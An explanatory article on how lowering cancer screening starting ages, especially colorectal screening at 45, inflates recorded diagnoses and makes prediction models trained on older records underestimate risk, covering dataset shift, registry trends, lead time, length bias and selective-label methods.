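# How changes in cancer screening guidelines make older prediction models miss newly detected cases

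## Prediction models, screening guidelines and the problem in one example

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that computes a person's risk of a medical outcome from known facts such as age, past diagnoses and blood test results. Developers build these models from old health records, and clinics then use them on new patients. Medical practice can change in the meantime, for instance because of a new guideline on screening, which means testing people without symptoms to find disease early. When a guideline lowers the starting age for screening, doctors begin to find cancers in people they would previously have left untested. A model built on the earlier records tends to miss those cancers.

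Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) give a short example in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*. Suppose that from a certain year cancer screening starts at 45 instead of 50. A model trained on data from the year before is then more likely to miss the cancers that doctors find in people aged 45 to 50, because nobody screened people of that age before. The old model does badly for people in this age range who also receive a cancer diagnosis. Most people of that age have no cancer, and a low score is still right for them. Nobody can identify the affected group in advance, because membership depends on a diagnosis that has yet to happen.

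Ji and colleagues use this example to illustrate a definition, and they did not measure the effect. Their own case studies concern kidney tests, the 2020 pandemic, inpatient consultations and nursing care. The example is plausible, and the United States has since made such a change, lowering the starting age for colorectal screening from 50 to 45. But researchers would still need data to determine how many cancers an older model misses and whether the number is large enough to matter in a clinic.

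### How developers build and test a risk model

Some prediction models are already part of routine care. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* gives the example of QRISK3, which calculates a person's chance of developing certain heart and cerebrovascular diseases over the next ten years. Doctors use the result to decide on preventive treatment. A cancer prediction model works in much the same way.

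The developer picks a prediction date for each patient and turns everything recorded in a fixed window before that date into features, usually numbers or yes-or-no entries. The label the model has to predict is whether the diagnosis of interest is recorded in a second window after that date. Ji and colleagues used more than 15,000 features, covering demographics, diagnoses, procedures, drugs, laboratory results and specialist visits in the past 30 days, and their label was whether the outcome occurred in the next three months. For diagnoses, they left out patients who already had the condition so that the model would predict only new cases.

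Next comes the fitting. In logistic regression, the method Ji and colleagues chose, each feature x gets a weight b, and the model adds up the weighted features to obtain a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

A computer searches for the weights that bring the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the labels in the training records. If few people under 50 have a cancer diagnosis in those records, the weights attached to age will lower the predicted probabilities for that group. The procedure cannot distinguish a person without cancer from a person with undiagnosed cancer, because both are labeled "no".

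Prediction windows vary with the model's purpose. *Predicting Early-Onset Colorectal Cancer in Individuals Below Screening Age Using Machine Learning*, for example, studied patients under 45 in the OneFlorida+ research network. It built separate models for colon and rectal cancer and tested prediction windows of 0, 1, 3 and 5 years. Its age limit was the recommended screening age, so a guideline determined which patients were included.

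Clinics act on a predicted probability by setting a threshold. People who score above it might get a telephone call or an offer of colonoscopy. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy* describes one algorithm, based mainly on blood counts and demographic data, whose threshold flagged 3% of a community population for investigation. A lower threshold would catch more cancers but also send more healthy people for tests.

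A model must be tested on records that were not used to fit it. It is easy to set aside a random portion of the same data, but those patients were subject to the same guideline as the rest, so the test cannot show how the model performs when the guideline changes. Testing on later records is more demanding. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Early prediction of colorectal adenoma risk*, trained a model for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on 92,681 cases from 2012 to 2022 and tested it on 19,265 cases from 2023. Even this kind of test can detect only the effects of changes in practice that had reached the records by the test year.

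### Models that read records and models that read scans

Many medical AI systems look for disease that is already visible in images such as mammograms or chest X-rays. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021) point out in *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* that in an image the disease causes the pixels, whereas a model that forecasts a future outcome from records treats the features as causes of the outcome. A new starting age for screening does not change how a given tumour looks on a scan, but it changes how often a 47-year-old's record later contains a cancer diagnosis, and a model that reads records has learned that frequency.

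Changes in practice can also affect models that read scans. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) cite a hip-fracture model that relied on particular X-ray scanners and technicians. Their *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* reports that the model had picked up the scanner's make and the date of the X-ray order from the image alone, and that its performance dropped significantly once researchers compared patients who matched on such details. A lower screening age would also mean scanning younger people, perhaps with smaller tumours. Still, the case Ji and colleagues describe is about records.

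### Sensitivity, AUC and calibration

Whether an older model "misses" cancers depends on how one counts, and three measures do most of the counting.

Sensitivity is the share of cases that the model flags. If 20 of 10,000 people receive a cancer diagnosis in the next six months, and the model flags 300 people, including 7 of those 20, its sensitivity is 7/20, or 35%. These invented numbers match the performance of the blood-count algorithm above, which flagged 3% of people, including 35% of those diagnosed with colorectal cancer over the following six months. The denominator includes only cancers diagnosed in that period, so tumours that stayed hidden don't affect the model's sensitivity. More screening enlarges the denominator even if no more people develop cancer.

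AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. If two people with cancer score 8% and 3%, and three without it score 5%, 2% and 1%, there are six possible pairs of a case and a non-case. The case scores higher in every pair except 3% against 5%, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5. *Toward Precision Colorectal Cancer Screening* reports that clinical risk models for colorectal cancer commonly reach about 0.60 to 0.75, so they sort people only roughly even before screening guidelines change.

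Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every score in the example would leave it at 0.83. Errors of that kind show up in calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. A common summary is the number of observed cases divided by the number expected (O/E). If a model gives each of 1,000 people a 1% risk, it predicts 10 cases. If 15 occur, O/E is 1.5 and the model has underestimated the risk.

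The overall ratio of observed to expected cases (O/E) can be good even when the ratio in a subgroup is bad. Suppose a model predicts 5 cases among people aged 45 to 49 and 45 among older people, and doctors record 10 and 40. Overall O/E is 1, because 50 cases were expected and 50 observed, but O/E among the younger people is 2.

In practice, calibration seems to worsen more often than discrimination, which AUC measures. Guo and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of how models perform as clinical data change. All 11 that evaluated calibration found that it had worsened over time, whereas only three of the 12 that evaluated discrimination reported a decline. The studies were mostly about hospital and surgical patients, so these proportions may not apply to cancer screening. Still, they suggest that a hospital that monitors only AUC could miss worsening calibration.

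### Who issues screening guidelines, and who follows them

The two American bodies that matter most here are the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) and the American Cancer Society (ACS). The USPSTF, created in 1984, has 16 volunteer members who are experts in prevention and primary care. It makes recommendations for primary care clinicians about people with no signs or symptoms of the disease. The ACS, a private non-profit organisation, publishes its own cancer screening recommendations. The two do not always agree or act in the same year, so it is hard to say when "the guideline" changed.

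Insurers must cover, at no cost to the patient, any preventive service that the Task Force grades A or B, as AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) explains. A recommendation from the ACS does not by itself trigger that federal requirement. The Task Force's membership and timetable therefore have some practical importance. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed its chair and vice chair in May 2026 and appointed eight new members in September, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health panel* (2026). In November the panel held its first meeting on recommendations since March 2025.

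Even a top-grade recommendation is only advice, and nobody has to have a colonoscopy at 45. A doctor has to raise the subject, the patient has to agree, and the test has to take place, and some people drop out at each step. Uptake is the share of eligible people who get screened. If uptake among people in their late forties is 20% in the first year, the other 80% will have records much like those of the year before. Guo and colleagues list new guidelines among the causes of change in clinical data, and note that these changes can be abrupt, gradual, incremental or recurring. A lower screening age has an exact publication date, but its effect on the records will usually be gradual.

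Testing can also spread without any guideline. In their supplement, Finlayson and colleagues mention the "Angelina Jolie effect", a rise in the number of people seeking genetic testing for breast cancer risk after a celebrity's case became public.

### Three things that can change between training and use

Temporal dataset shift is a difference, caused by change over time, between the data used to build a model and the data it is later used on. An extreme case occurred at the University of Michigan Hospital, which ran a widely used model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson and colleagues report that the pandemic changed the mix of patients and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, the model began to raise false alerts, and the hospital switched it off in April 2020.

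Writing X for the features and Y for the recorded outcome, researchers sort such shifts by what has changed:

- The mix of patients, P(X), changes in covariate shift. A city hospital acquires rural primary care practices, and a different population starts to fill its records.
- The frequency of the outcome, P(Y), changes in label shift, also called prior probability shift. In the claims data of Ji and colleagues, the share of people who received a colonoscopy fell from 1.2% to 0.8% in 2020.
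- The outcome given the features, P(Y|X), changes in concept shift, also called conditional shift. As statins came into wide use, the same set of risk factors came to mean a lower risk of heart disease than older models predicted.

The kinds overlap, because the overall frequency of an outcome depends on both the mix of patients and the risk within each group. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are younger, with 1 recorded cancer per 1,000 people, and half are older, with 3 per 1,000. The overall rate is 2 per 1,000. If the older share grows to three quarters, the rate rises to 2.5. If the shares stay equal but the younger group's rate doubles to 2 per 1,000, the overall rate also rises to 2.5. A model that accounts for age remains correct in the first situation but underestimates every younger patient's risk by half in the second. The clinic cannot tell from the overall rate alone which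 situation it is in.

Authors also disagree about how strictly to define each kind of shift. Guo and colleagues reserve "covariate shift" for cases in which P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes dropping the second condition because an unmeasured factor can easily change both. The looser definition seems to fit screening guidelines better, since new testing rules can alter a model's inputs as well as its labels. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the example of an update to diagnostic screening after which certain laboratory values that a model relies on heavily appear less often in the records.

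In Ji and colleagues' opening example, the main change is in P(Y|X). A 47-year-old now has a higher chance of a cancer diagnosis than one with an identical record a year earlier, because a doctor may now offer a test. The chance of actually having cancer need not have changed. The overall frequency of diagnosis, P(Y), therefore rises, and P(X) also changes once screening tests appear among the features.

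## From a lower screening age to more diagnoses: colorectal cancer at 45 to 49

Colorectal cancer starts in the colon or the rectum, usually as a small growth called a polyp. Until 2018, both the ACS and the USPSTF advised people at average risk to start screening at 50. Meanwhile, the disease was becoming more common in younger adults. *Colorectal Cancer Screening Uptake Across Age Groups in an Academic Health System* describes a birth-cohort effect, in which people born after 1960 have a higher risk than people born earlier. The ACS lowered its starting age to 45 in May 2018. In the ACS's *What You Need to Know About the Latest Colorectal Cancer Screening Recommendations*, its chief scientific officer, William Dahut, attributes the change to rising rates in younger adults.

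The 2018 recommendation, summarised in the American Cancer Society's *Colorectal Cancer Screening Guidelines*, lets people choose between a stool test and a visual examination. The visual examination is usually a colonoscopy, during which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and can remove polyps. Anyone with a positive stool test also needs a colonoscopy, so a person who skips it will usually have no cancer diagnosis in the records, even if they have cancer.

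The USPSTF made the same change three years later, on 18 May 2021. Its *Colorectal Cancer* (2021) gives screening a grade B at ages 45 to 49 and a grade A at 50 to 75. Either grade requires insurers to pay for screening, so people in their late forties gained a federal guarantee of free screening, which the ACS's 2018 change had not given them. The USPSTF's change added about 21 million adults to the eligible population, an increase of 22%.

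Not all doctors had reason to adopt the new starting age of 45. *Long-Term Effectiveness Associated With Fecal Immunochemical Testing for Early-Age Screening* points out that it was based mainly on modelling studies, which extrapolated from experience with people aged 50 to 75, rather than on trials in people in their forties. Montminy, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note in *Stage-Stratified Incidence Rates of Colorectal Adenocarcinoma Among Patients Aged 46 to 49* that the American College of Physicians kept its starting age at 50 because trial evidence was lacking.

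### How many people took the test

Newly eligible adults are less likely than older ones to have discussed colorectal screening with a clinician, according to Gotkine and Sohrabi (2026), in *AACR: Younger Adults Less Likely to Have Discussed CRC Screening With Clinician*. Participation also depends on how screening is offered. ACP Gastroenterology's *Colorectal cancer screening rising in younger populations* (2025) describes a trial in which a large health system randomly assigned 20,509 patients aged 45 to 49 to four kinds of invitation. One group received the system's usual offer, a mailed fecal immunochemical test (FIT), which is a home kit that detects blood in the stool, and 26.2% of that group completed some form of screening within six months. Among patients who first had to make an active choice, participation was 16.4% when they were offered FIT, 14.5% when they were offered colonoscopy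 and 17.4% when they could pick either. A health system could therefore considerably change how many patients it screens by changing its invitations, even without a new guideline.

The best national figures on uptake come from the National Health Interview Survey, which asks people whether they have been tested. Jessica Star and colleagues at the ACS analysed answers from more than 50,000 adults and found the following for ages 45 to 49:

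| Up to date with screening, ages 45 to 49 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any test | 20.8% | 19.7% | 33.7% |
| Colonoscopy | 19.5% | 17.8% | 27.7% |
| Stool test | 1.3% | 2.7% | 7.1% |

About a fifth of this age group had already had a test in 2019, before insurers had to cover it. Some of them probably had a family history of the disease, since people at higher risk often start screening earlier, and some may have had a colonoscopy because of symptoms. Uptake stayed mostly stable in the other age groups.

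Other sources give 37% for 2023 instead of 34%. The American Cancer Society's *Two New ACS Studies Report Surge in Colorectal Cancer Screening and Early Diagnosis* (2025) explains that the 34% figure counts stool DNA tests only for people who had also had an older type of stool test at some point. The researchers used this restriction to match the 2019 survey's questions. Without it, uptake was 20% in 2021 and 37% in 2023.

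Hospital data show a much larger increase. AJMC's *Colorectal Cancer Screening In Younger Adults Increases After Guideline Changes* (2025) describes a study of more than 7.8 million screenings at over 1,350 US hospitals from 2016 to 2024. People aged 45 to 49 accounted for 2.9% of screenings before the guidelines changed and 17.8% afterwards. Monthly screenings rose by 955% in this age group and by 46% among people aged 50 to 75, which is consistent with the younger group's larger share.

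The 17.8% is a share of tests rather than of people, so it does not measure uptake. The hospital study also leaves out home tests. It counts tests month by month, whereas the survey counts everyone who is up to date, including a person whose last colonoscopy was eight years ago. For cancer records, the monthly count is arguably more informative, since an old colonoscopy produces no new diagnosis.

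Still other data suggest slower progress, with the health-system study of uptake across age groups citing a completion rate of only 13.9% at ages 45 to 49 after the 2021 change. Such studies may count only tests that appear in certain records, so this rate doesn't necessarily contradict the survey. In all of these data, screening is much less common at ages 45 to 49 than at older ages. Coleman King, King and colleagues (2025) found in *Baseline Estimates of Colorectal Cancer Screening Among Adults Aged 45 to 75* that 61.4% of the whole age range was up to date with screening in 2022.

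In Star's analysis, screening uptake rose in every racial and ethnic group but did not change among people without insurance or those who had not finished high school. Those two groups can therefore have contributed few of any cancers that screening added to the records after 2021.

### What the cancer registries recorded

Elizabeth Schafer and colleagues, also at the ACS, looked for the effect on diagnoses in a research letter published in *JAMA* in August 2025. They used data from cancer registries in 21 areas of the United States, part of a federal programme called SEER, on 219,373 colorectal cancers diagnosed from 2004 to 2022 in adults aged 20 to 54. They sorted the cancers by age, position in the bowel and stage, and adjusted the rates for late reporting. A local-stage cancer has not spread beyond where it started and usually causes no symptoms. A regional cancer has reached nearby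 tissue or lymph nodes, and a distant one has reached other organs.

At ages 45 to 49, incidence (the number of new diagnoses per 100,000 people per year) rose by 1.1% a year from 2004 to 2019. From 2019 to 2022 it rose by 12.0% a year (95% confidence interval 6.5% to 14.6%). At that rate, incidence increased by about 40% over the three years, compared with about 3% at the earlier rate.

Most of the acceleration came from local-stage tumours. Their incidence rose from 9.4 per 100,000 in 2019 to 11.7 in 2021 and 17.5 in 2022, according to ACP Gastroenterology. Before 2019, local-stage colon cancer rates had been stable and local-stage rectal cancer rates had been declining. They then rose by 18.8% and 25.1% a year, respectively.

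The age groups on either side serve as a rough control, because their starting age for screening did not change over the same years. The registries recorded no such change in trend in these groups. Incidence rose by 1.6% a year among people aged 20 to 39 from 2004, and by 2.0% to 2.6% a year among those aged 40 to 44 and 50 to 54 from 2012. The incidence of local-stage cancer was stable in the youngest group. In the two neighbouring groups it rose by 2.5% to 3.1% a year from 2016 or 2017, but only for rectal cancer.

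These controls are imperfect. People aged 50 to 54 were already eligible for screening, and their rate will also change as more of them enter that age group after being tested in their forties. That effect must still have been small in 2022, because few people in the group had been tested before turning 50.

### Screening, a real increase, or catch-up after the pandemic

Schafer and colleagues infer from the age, stage and timing of the cases that the rise probably reflects first-time screening of people who had cancer without symptoms. A more direct test would compare screen-detected cases, found by testing people without symptoms, with symptom-detected cases, found because people sought care.

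Another possible explanation is that more people in their late forties are getting cancer. Distant-stage cases help to test this, because screening mainly adds early tumours. Advanced cancers kept increasing in this age group, but without the sudden jump that appeared in local ones. Cunningham writes in *Higher colon cancer rates may reflect earlier screening success* that the steep climb did not occur for advanced cancers, but this does not mean they were stable. Schafer describes "consistent increases of distant-stage diagnoses in this age group", and the American Cancer Society reports that advanced disease has risen by 1.7% to 2.9% a year since 2004 in adults under 45, and faster than that over the past decade at ages 45 to 54.

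Other evidence also points to a real underlying increase in disease. Montminy and colleagues examined registry data from 2000 to 2020, almost entirely before the USPSTF's change, and The Hospitalist (2024) reports that they found regional and distant cancers increasing at ages 46 to 49. Deaths have also risen, and Rebecca Siegel of the ACS says in The ASCO Post that the climbing risk of death in younger generations confirms "a real uptick in disease". This argument seems strong because extra testing, though it can add diagnoses, should not increase deaths.

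A real increase of this size cannot account for the change in trend after 2019, though. Even if incidence at 45 to 49 had started to grow at 2.6% a year, the fastest rate in the neighbouring groups, it would have risen only about 8% by 2022. A new cause of cancer would also have had to affect people aged 45 to 49 but not those aged 44 or 50, and to produce mostly local tumours.

The pandemic is the other possible explanation. Many people missed appointments in 2020, so doctors may have found some of that year's cancers in 2021, and Schafer and colleagues say this could explain part of the 2021 rise. They measured the rise from 2019, so the pandemic did not affect their baseline. It also disrupted care for all ages. I would expect catch-up diagnoses to be most visible among people aged 50 to 54, who had relied on routine screening for years, but there was no comparable jump in their rate of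 local-stage cancer.

The 2021 figure is the weaker part of the evidence. Local-stage diagnoses were 25% higher in 2021 than in 2019, but the survey found no increase in the number of people up to date with screening. The survey may have been too coarse to pick up tests in the months after May 2021, or catch-up may have accounted for much of that year's increase in diagnoses. The further 50% rise in 2022 is harder to explain without screening, since catch-up should have been fading by then.

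### Why the first round finds so many cancers

Most colorectal cancers take years to develop, and for part of that time a test could find them before they cause symptoms. At any moment, a population therefore includes people with undiagnosed tumours who feel well. The first round of screening can find any of these tumours, including those that began several years earlier, whereas later rounds find only those that have grown since. The extra cancers found in the first round are called the backlog.

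The old starting age of 50 produced a similar effect. *Trends in Incidence of Early-Onset Colorectal Cancer in the United States* used registry data from 2000 to 2015 to compare diagnoses at each year of age. Localised colon cancer rose from 6.7 per 100,000 at age 49 to 12.8 at age 50, an increase of 91%. The increase was 53% for localised rectal cancer, 31% for regional colon cancer and 29% for regional rectal cancer. The bowel does not change so abruptly at 50, so many of the people diagnosed at that age must have had their tumours at 49 or earlier, before routine screening began.

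An invented example shows how a backlog of silent tumours affects the number of recorded cases. In a population of 100,000, 30 tumours a year become large enough for a test to detect, and each then stays silent for exactly three years. Without screening, doctors record 30 cases a year, and 90 silent tumours exist at any time. If a different fifth of the population has one perfect test at the start of each year for five years, each round of testing finds 18 silent tumours. The people tested then have no further cases for three years, because newly detectable tumours take that long to cause symptoms.

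| Year | Screen-detected | Symptom-detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 18 | 24 | 42 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| 3 | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| 4 | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| 5 | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| 6 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 7 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 8 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Over the eight years, doctors record 240 cases, the same number they would have recorded without screening. The tests only move diagnoses earlier and don't change how many people have cancer. Someone who saw only the first two years of data might conclude that cancer was becoming much more common.

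Lead time is how much earlier screening leads to a diagnosis. In the example it is up to three years. If a tumour would have caused symptoms at 51 and a test finds it at 48, the case moves from the statistics for people in their early fifties to those for people in their late forties. Lead time also lengthens measured survival, which is counted from diagnosis. A patient who dies at 56 has survived five years if diagnosed at 51 and eight if diagnosed at 48, even if earlier treatment did not prolong the patient's life. Early treatment often helps with colorectal cancer, but lead time is one reason to be careful when comparing survival between screen-detected and symptom-detected patients.

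Screening also changes which tumours enter the records. Suppose 15 fast-growing and 15 slow-growing tumours become detectable each year, and the fast ones cause symptoms after one year and the slow ones after five. At any moment, 15 fast tumours and 75 slow ones are detectable but not yet causing symptoms. A single round of screening will therefore find five slow tumours for every fast one, although the two kinds are equally common among cases found through symptoms. This over-representation of slow-growing tumours is called length bias. The patients it adds may well differ from earlier patients in their symptoms and blood tests, which matters for a model trained on those earlier patients.

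In the extreme case, screening finds a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death, either because it grows so slowly or because the person would have died of something else first. This is called overdiagnosis, and it can happen even when the pathologist correctly identifies cancer under the microscope. The best-known example is PSA testing for prostate cancer. Overdiagnosis is probably less common at 45 to 49 than in an older population, because relatively few people that age die of other causes within a few years, but the registry data cannot rule it out. In the table above, the early surplus and the later deficit cancel out. With overdiagnosis, the later deficit would offset only part of the surplus, and researchers would need many more years of data to see that.

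### Why the rise may partly reverse

If backlog explains much of the increase, the rate at 45 to 49 should eventually fall from its peak. It should stay above its earlier level, because more people with undetected tumours turn 45 every year, and screening will keep finding some cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed in the early fifties. The jump in diagnoses that registries used to show at 50 should gradually move to 45.

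Removing polyps during colonoscopy can also prevent cancers, which lowers the rate further, but only years later. *Looking at randomized trials with the critical eyes of epidemiologists* cites the US National Polyp Study of 1993, in which people who had polyps removed went on to have 76% fewer colorectal cancers than the general population. That study was observational, and people who get colonoscopies may be healthier to begin with. But colorectal cancer incidence in the United States has almost halved since the 1990s, as screening colonoscopy spread, and all of the decline was in people over 50.

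The rise in the younger group had not reversed by 2023. *Temporal Trends in Six Major Cancers* found that early-onset colorectal cancer, usually defined as cancer diagnosed before 50, rose by more than 5% a year in both sexes from 2018 to 2023, the last year of its data. That definition includes many people younger than 45, but those aged 45 to 49 account for about half of all diagnoses before 50, according to American Cancer Society statistics. Only about a third of people aged 45 to 49 were up to date with screening in 2023, so many had yet to have their first test, and a peak by that year would have been surprising.

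The timing of diagnoses will also depend on which tests people choose. Someone with a clear colonoscopy at 45 is not due for another until 55, so screening is unlikely to find a cancer in that person before then. Someone who uses FIT should repeat it every year and could have a cancer found at any round. Records from 2022 may therefore be a poor guide to diagnoses in 2030, even if the starting age stays at 45.

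### New tests at the same starting age

The ACS updated its guideline on 27 May 2026 and kept the starting age at 45. Dahut explains that rates at ages 40 to 44 are less than half those at 45 to 49, too low to justify screening everyone. Some of that gap now presumably comes from screening itself, which raises the recorded rate at 45 to 49 but not at 40 to 44.

The American Cancer Society (2026) added two stool tests to its list of tests, both of which people can do at home every three years. They are an updated version of Cologuard, which detects DNA markers and blood, and ColoSense, which detects RNA markers and blood. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) gives their sensitivity for cancer as 93.9% and 94.4%, respectively. The society also added a blood test, Shield, but only for people who decline or do not complete one of the preferred tests. More than 20 million eligible Americans have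 not had the recommended screening, and the hope is that some of them will accept a blood draw.

If they do, the records will gain cases from people whom earlier screening never reached. But the later decline could be smaller. *The Best Screening Colon Cancer Screening Test Is the One You Actually Get* (Gounder, 2026) reports that Shield misses 87% of precancerous growths. Most such growths therefore stay in place after a negative result, whereas a doctor could have removed them during a colonoscopy. Two groups screened at the same rate could have quite different numbers of cancers five or ten years later, depending on which tests they used.

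Whether people get the new tests depends partly on the USPSTF. The *Clinician Summary* of its 2021 recommendation lists methods including colonoscopy, FIT and a stool DNA test, but no blood test. Gounder notes that the list also omits ColoSense and the new version of Cologuard, so private insurers can decide whether to pay for any of the three new tests. They would be required to pay only if the USPSTF issued a new recommendation.

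That could take a while. The health department abruptly cancelled the panel's July 2025 meeting, and a government shutdown prevented the one planned for that November, Reuters reports. The drafts before the panel in November 2026 concerned cervical cancer, alcohol use and perinatal depression, according to AcademyHealth. In the meantime, if two 47-year-olds have identical health records and are both unwilling to have a colonoscopy or a stool test, one may be screened and the other not, because only one has an insurer that pays for the blood test.

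## What a model learns when only some people are tested

People with undiagnosed tumours are labelled healthy in the training data, so the number labelled as having cancer depends on how many people get tested as well as how many have the disease. A short formula separates these two effects.

### The recorded diagnosis as a product

Take a person with features x who has a tumour that a test could find, and a prediction window of one year. Symptoms may lead to a diagnosis in that year, with probability s. If they do not, the person may still go for screening, with probability u (the uptake), and the test then finds the tumour with probability d (its sensitivity). Adding the two routes together, and multiplying by the chance of having the disease at all, gives the chance of a recorded diagnosis:

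P(recorded | x) = P(disease | x) × [s + (1 − s) × u × d]

The term in brackets is the share of tumours that are recorded. If s is 0.4, u is 0.2 and d is 0.9, the share is 0.51, so about half of the tumours are missing from that year's labels. The order of the two routes doesn't matter, because the term also equals 1 − (1 − s)(1 − u × d), the chance that a tumour is recorded through at least one of them.

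The formula assumes that nobody without cancer is diagnosed with it, which is nearly true because a pathologist examines the tissue. It also assumes that everyone with a positive stool test has the follow-up colonoscopy; if some people skip it, d has to be lower than the test's own sensitivity. A third assumption is that, among people with the same x, those with and without a hidden tumour are equally likely to go for screening. This fails if, for example, a family history missing from the records prompts someone to have a colonoscopy. The formula also leaves out tumours and polyps removed through earlier screening, so it suits the first round of screening better than later ones.

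Computer scientists study the same problem as learning from positive and unlabeled data, where some true cases are labeled and no one else is. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, call the chance that a true case gets a label the propensity score, e(x). The bracket is one version of e(x). A developer who knows e(x) can divide the recorded risk by it to get the true risk. Without e(x), the records alone can't determine the true risk, because a group in which 1% have cancer and doctors find every case produces the same labels as a group in which 2% have cancer and doctors find half. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of the field, concludes that learning in that situation requires additional assumptions.

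### What a lower starting age changes

A guideline that lowers the starting age raises u in only one age band. The bracketed term grows while P(disease | x), s and d stay the same, so the chance of a recorded diagnosis grows in proportion. This increase is the shift in P(Y|X). If an older model was perfectly calibrated for this age band, its ratio of observed to expected cases becomes the new bracketed term divided by the old one.

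Screening can rise steeply at the age when guidelines start to recommend it. In 2006, guidelines recommended mammograms from age 40. *Are U.S. cancer screening test patterns consistent with guideline recommendations* used a survey from that year and found that 22% of women aged 39 had had a mammogram in the past year, compared with 36% at age 40 and 47% at 41. The figure for 40-year-olds understates the response to the guideline, because some of them had turned 40 only weeks before the interview.

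A model trained on such records learns the step as an effect of age, because u is not among its features. Logistic regression with a single weight for age can only fit a smooth curve, so it will tend to overestimate recorded risk just below the guideline age and underestimate it just above. A decision-tree model can reproduce a jump at 50 quite closely, but the jump will be in the wrong place once screening starts at 45.

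### Why rescaling the old predictions does not work

There is a simple remedy for an outcome that has become more common, and it requires no retraining. *Label Shift Estimators for Non-Ignorable Missing Data* (2023) describes how to multiply each predicted probability by the ratio of the new to the old overall frequency, and then rescale so that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1:

new P(y | x) ∝ old P(y | x) × new P(y) / old P(y)

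The remedy is valid under strict label shift, which requires that P(X|Y) stay fixed. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that the disease must become more or less common but still manifest "itself in the same way". *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of a model that detects pneumonia on X-rays. If more people catch pneumonia, the number of cases rises, but the disease looks the same on an X-ray.

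*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists evolving clinical practice among the causes of label shift, in which the proportion of cases changes but their features stay the same. Lowering the screening age changes clinical practice but does not fit this definition, because screen-detected cases differ from symptom-detected ones. In *Colorectal cancer pre-diagnostic symptoms are associated with anatomic cancer site*, a study of 626 patients, the cancer was still localised in 66.9% of those diagnosed through screening and 27.5% of those diagnosed because of symptoms. The most common symptoms were blood in the stool, changes to the stool and abdominal pain, and 11% of all patients had anaemia. Prediction models use these signs in patient records, and people whose cancer was found through screening mostly lack them.

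The differences extend to blood tests and general health. *The Relationship Between Co-morbidity, Screen-Detection and Outcome in Patients Undergoing Resection* found less systemic inflammation in Scottish patients with screen-detected cancer. In Australia, *Biology and Clinical Implications of Fecal Occult Blood Test Screen-Detected Colorectal Cancer* compared 473 patients from the national screening programme with 3,228 others. Based on anaesthetic risk scores, 78.9% of the screened patients were in the two fittest categories, compared with 66.0% of the rest. Most people in these studies were over 50, so the differences could be larger or smaller at 45 to 49.

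Rescaling therefore fails in two ways. If the overall frequency of recorded cancer rises from 0.20% to 0.22%, the correction raises nearly everyone's predicted risk by about 10%, including that of 65-year-olds, for whom nothing has changed. A developer could avoid this by rescaling only the predictions for ages 45 to 49, but a single multiplier would still treat people with and without symptoms alike within that band. Suppose s is 0.9 for people with rectal bleeding and 0.1 for people without symptoms, d is 0.9, and u rises from 0 to 0.3. The bracket then rises from 0.90 to 0.93 for people with bleeding, whose recorded risk barely changes, and from 0.10 to 0.34 for people without symptoms, whose recorded risk more than triples.

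Correcting for covariate shift gives more weight to the kinds of patients who have become more common. This does not help either, because it assumes that P(Y|X) has stayed the same.

### Breast cancer in women under 45

Data have selective labels when the outcome is known only for people someone chose to test. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) examines this problem in breast cancer, using records of 54,746 women from UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. All were 45 or younger at the start of a ten-year period, during which 51% had a mammogram. Doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3% of the women who had one. For the other 49%, there was almost no information about who had cancer.

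Their model describes the disease and the decision to test together. Each woman has a risk score r, which combines her recorded features x with a quantity z that stands for everything a doctor might notice but the data do not contain, such as pain:

r = x·β + z

P(disease) = σ(r)

P(tested) = σ(α × r + x·δ)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. The weights β measure how much each feature contributes to risk. The number α controls how steeply the chance of a test rises with risk. The weights δ account for reasons for testing other than risk, such as an age-based invitation. The features were a genetic risk score, any previous biopsy, age at first period, height, deprivation, race and age.

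Many combinations of these weights fit the data about equally well, because the data can't rule out that all the untested women had cancer, or that none did. Balachandar and her colleagues narrowed the possibilities with two constraints from outside the data. The prevalence constraint sets the share of all the women who have cancer at 2%, a figure from national statistics. Tested women with cancer make up about 1.5% of the whole group, so the rate among the untested must be roughly 1%. The expertise constraint sets some of the δ weights to zero, on the assumption that doctors mostly test according to risk. For instance, a woman's height should not affect her chance of a mammogram once her risk is known. The researchers left δ free only for age, genetics, race and deprivation.

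They also proved, for a simpler version of the model, that fixing one weight at a plausible value cannot on average make the estimates of the other weights less certain. In 200 simulated datasets with known weights, both constraints brought nearly all the estimates closer to the true values.

### How an invitation at 50 bent the age curve

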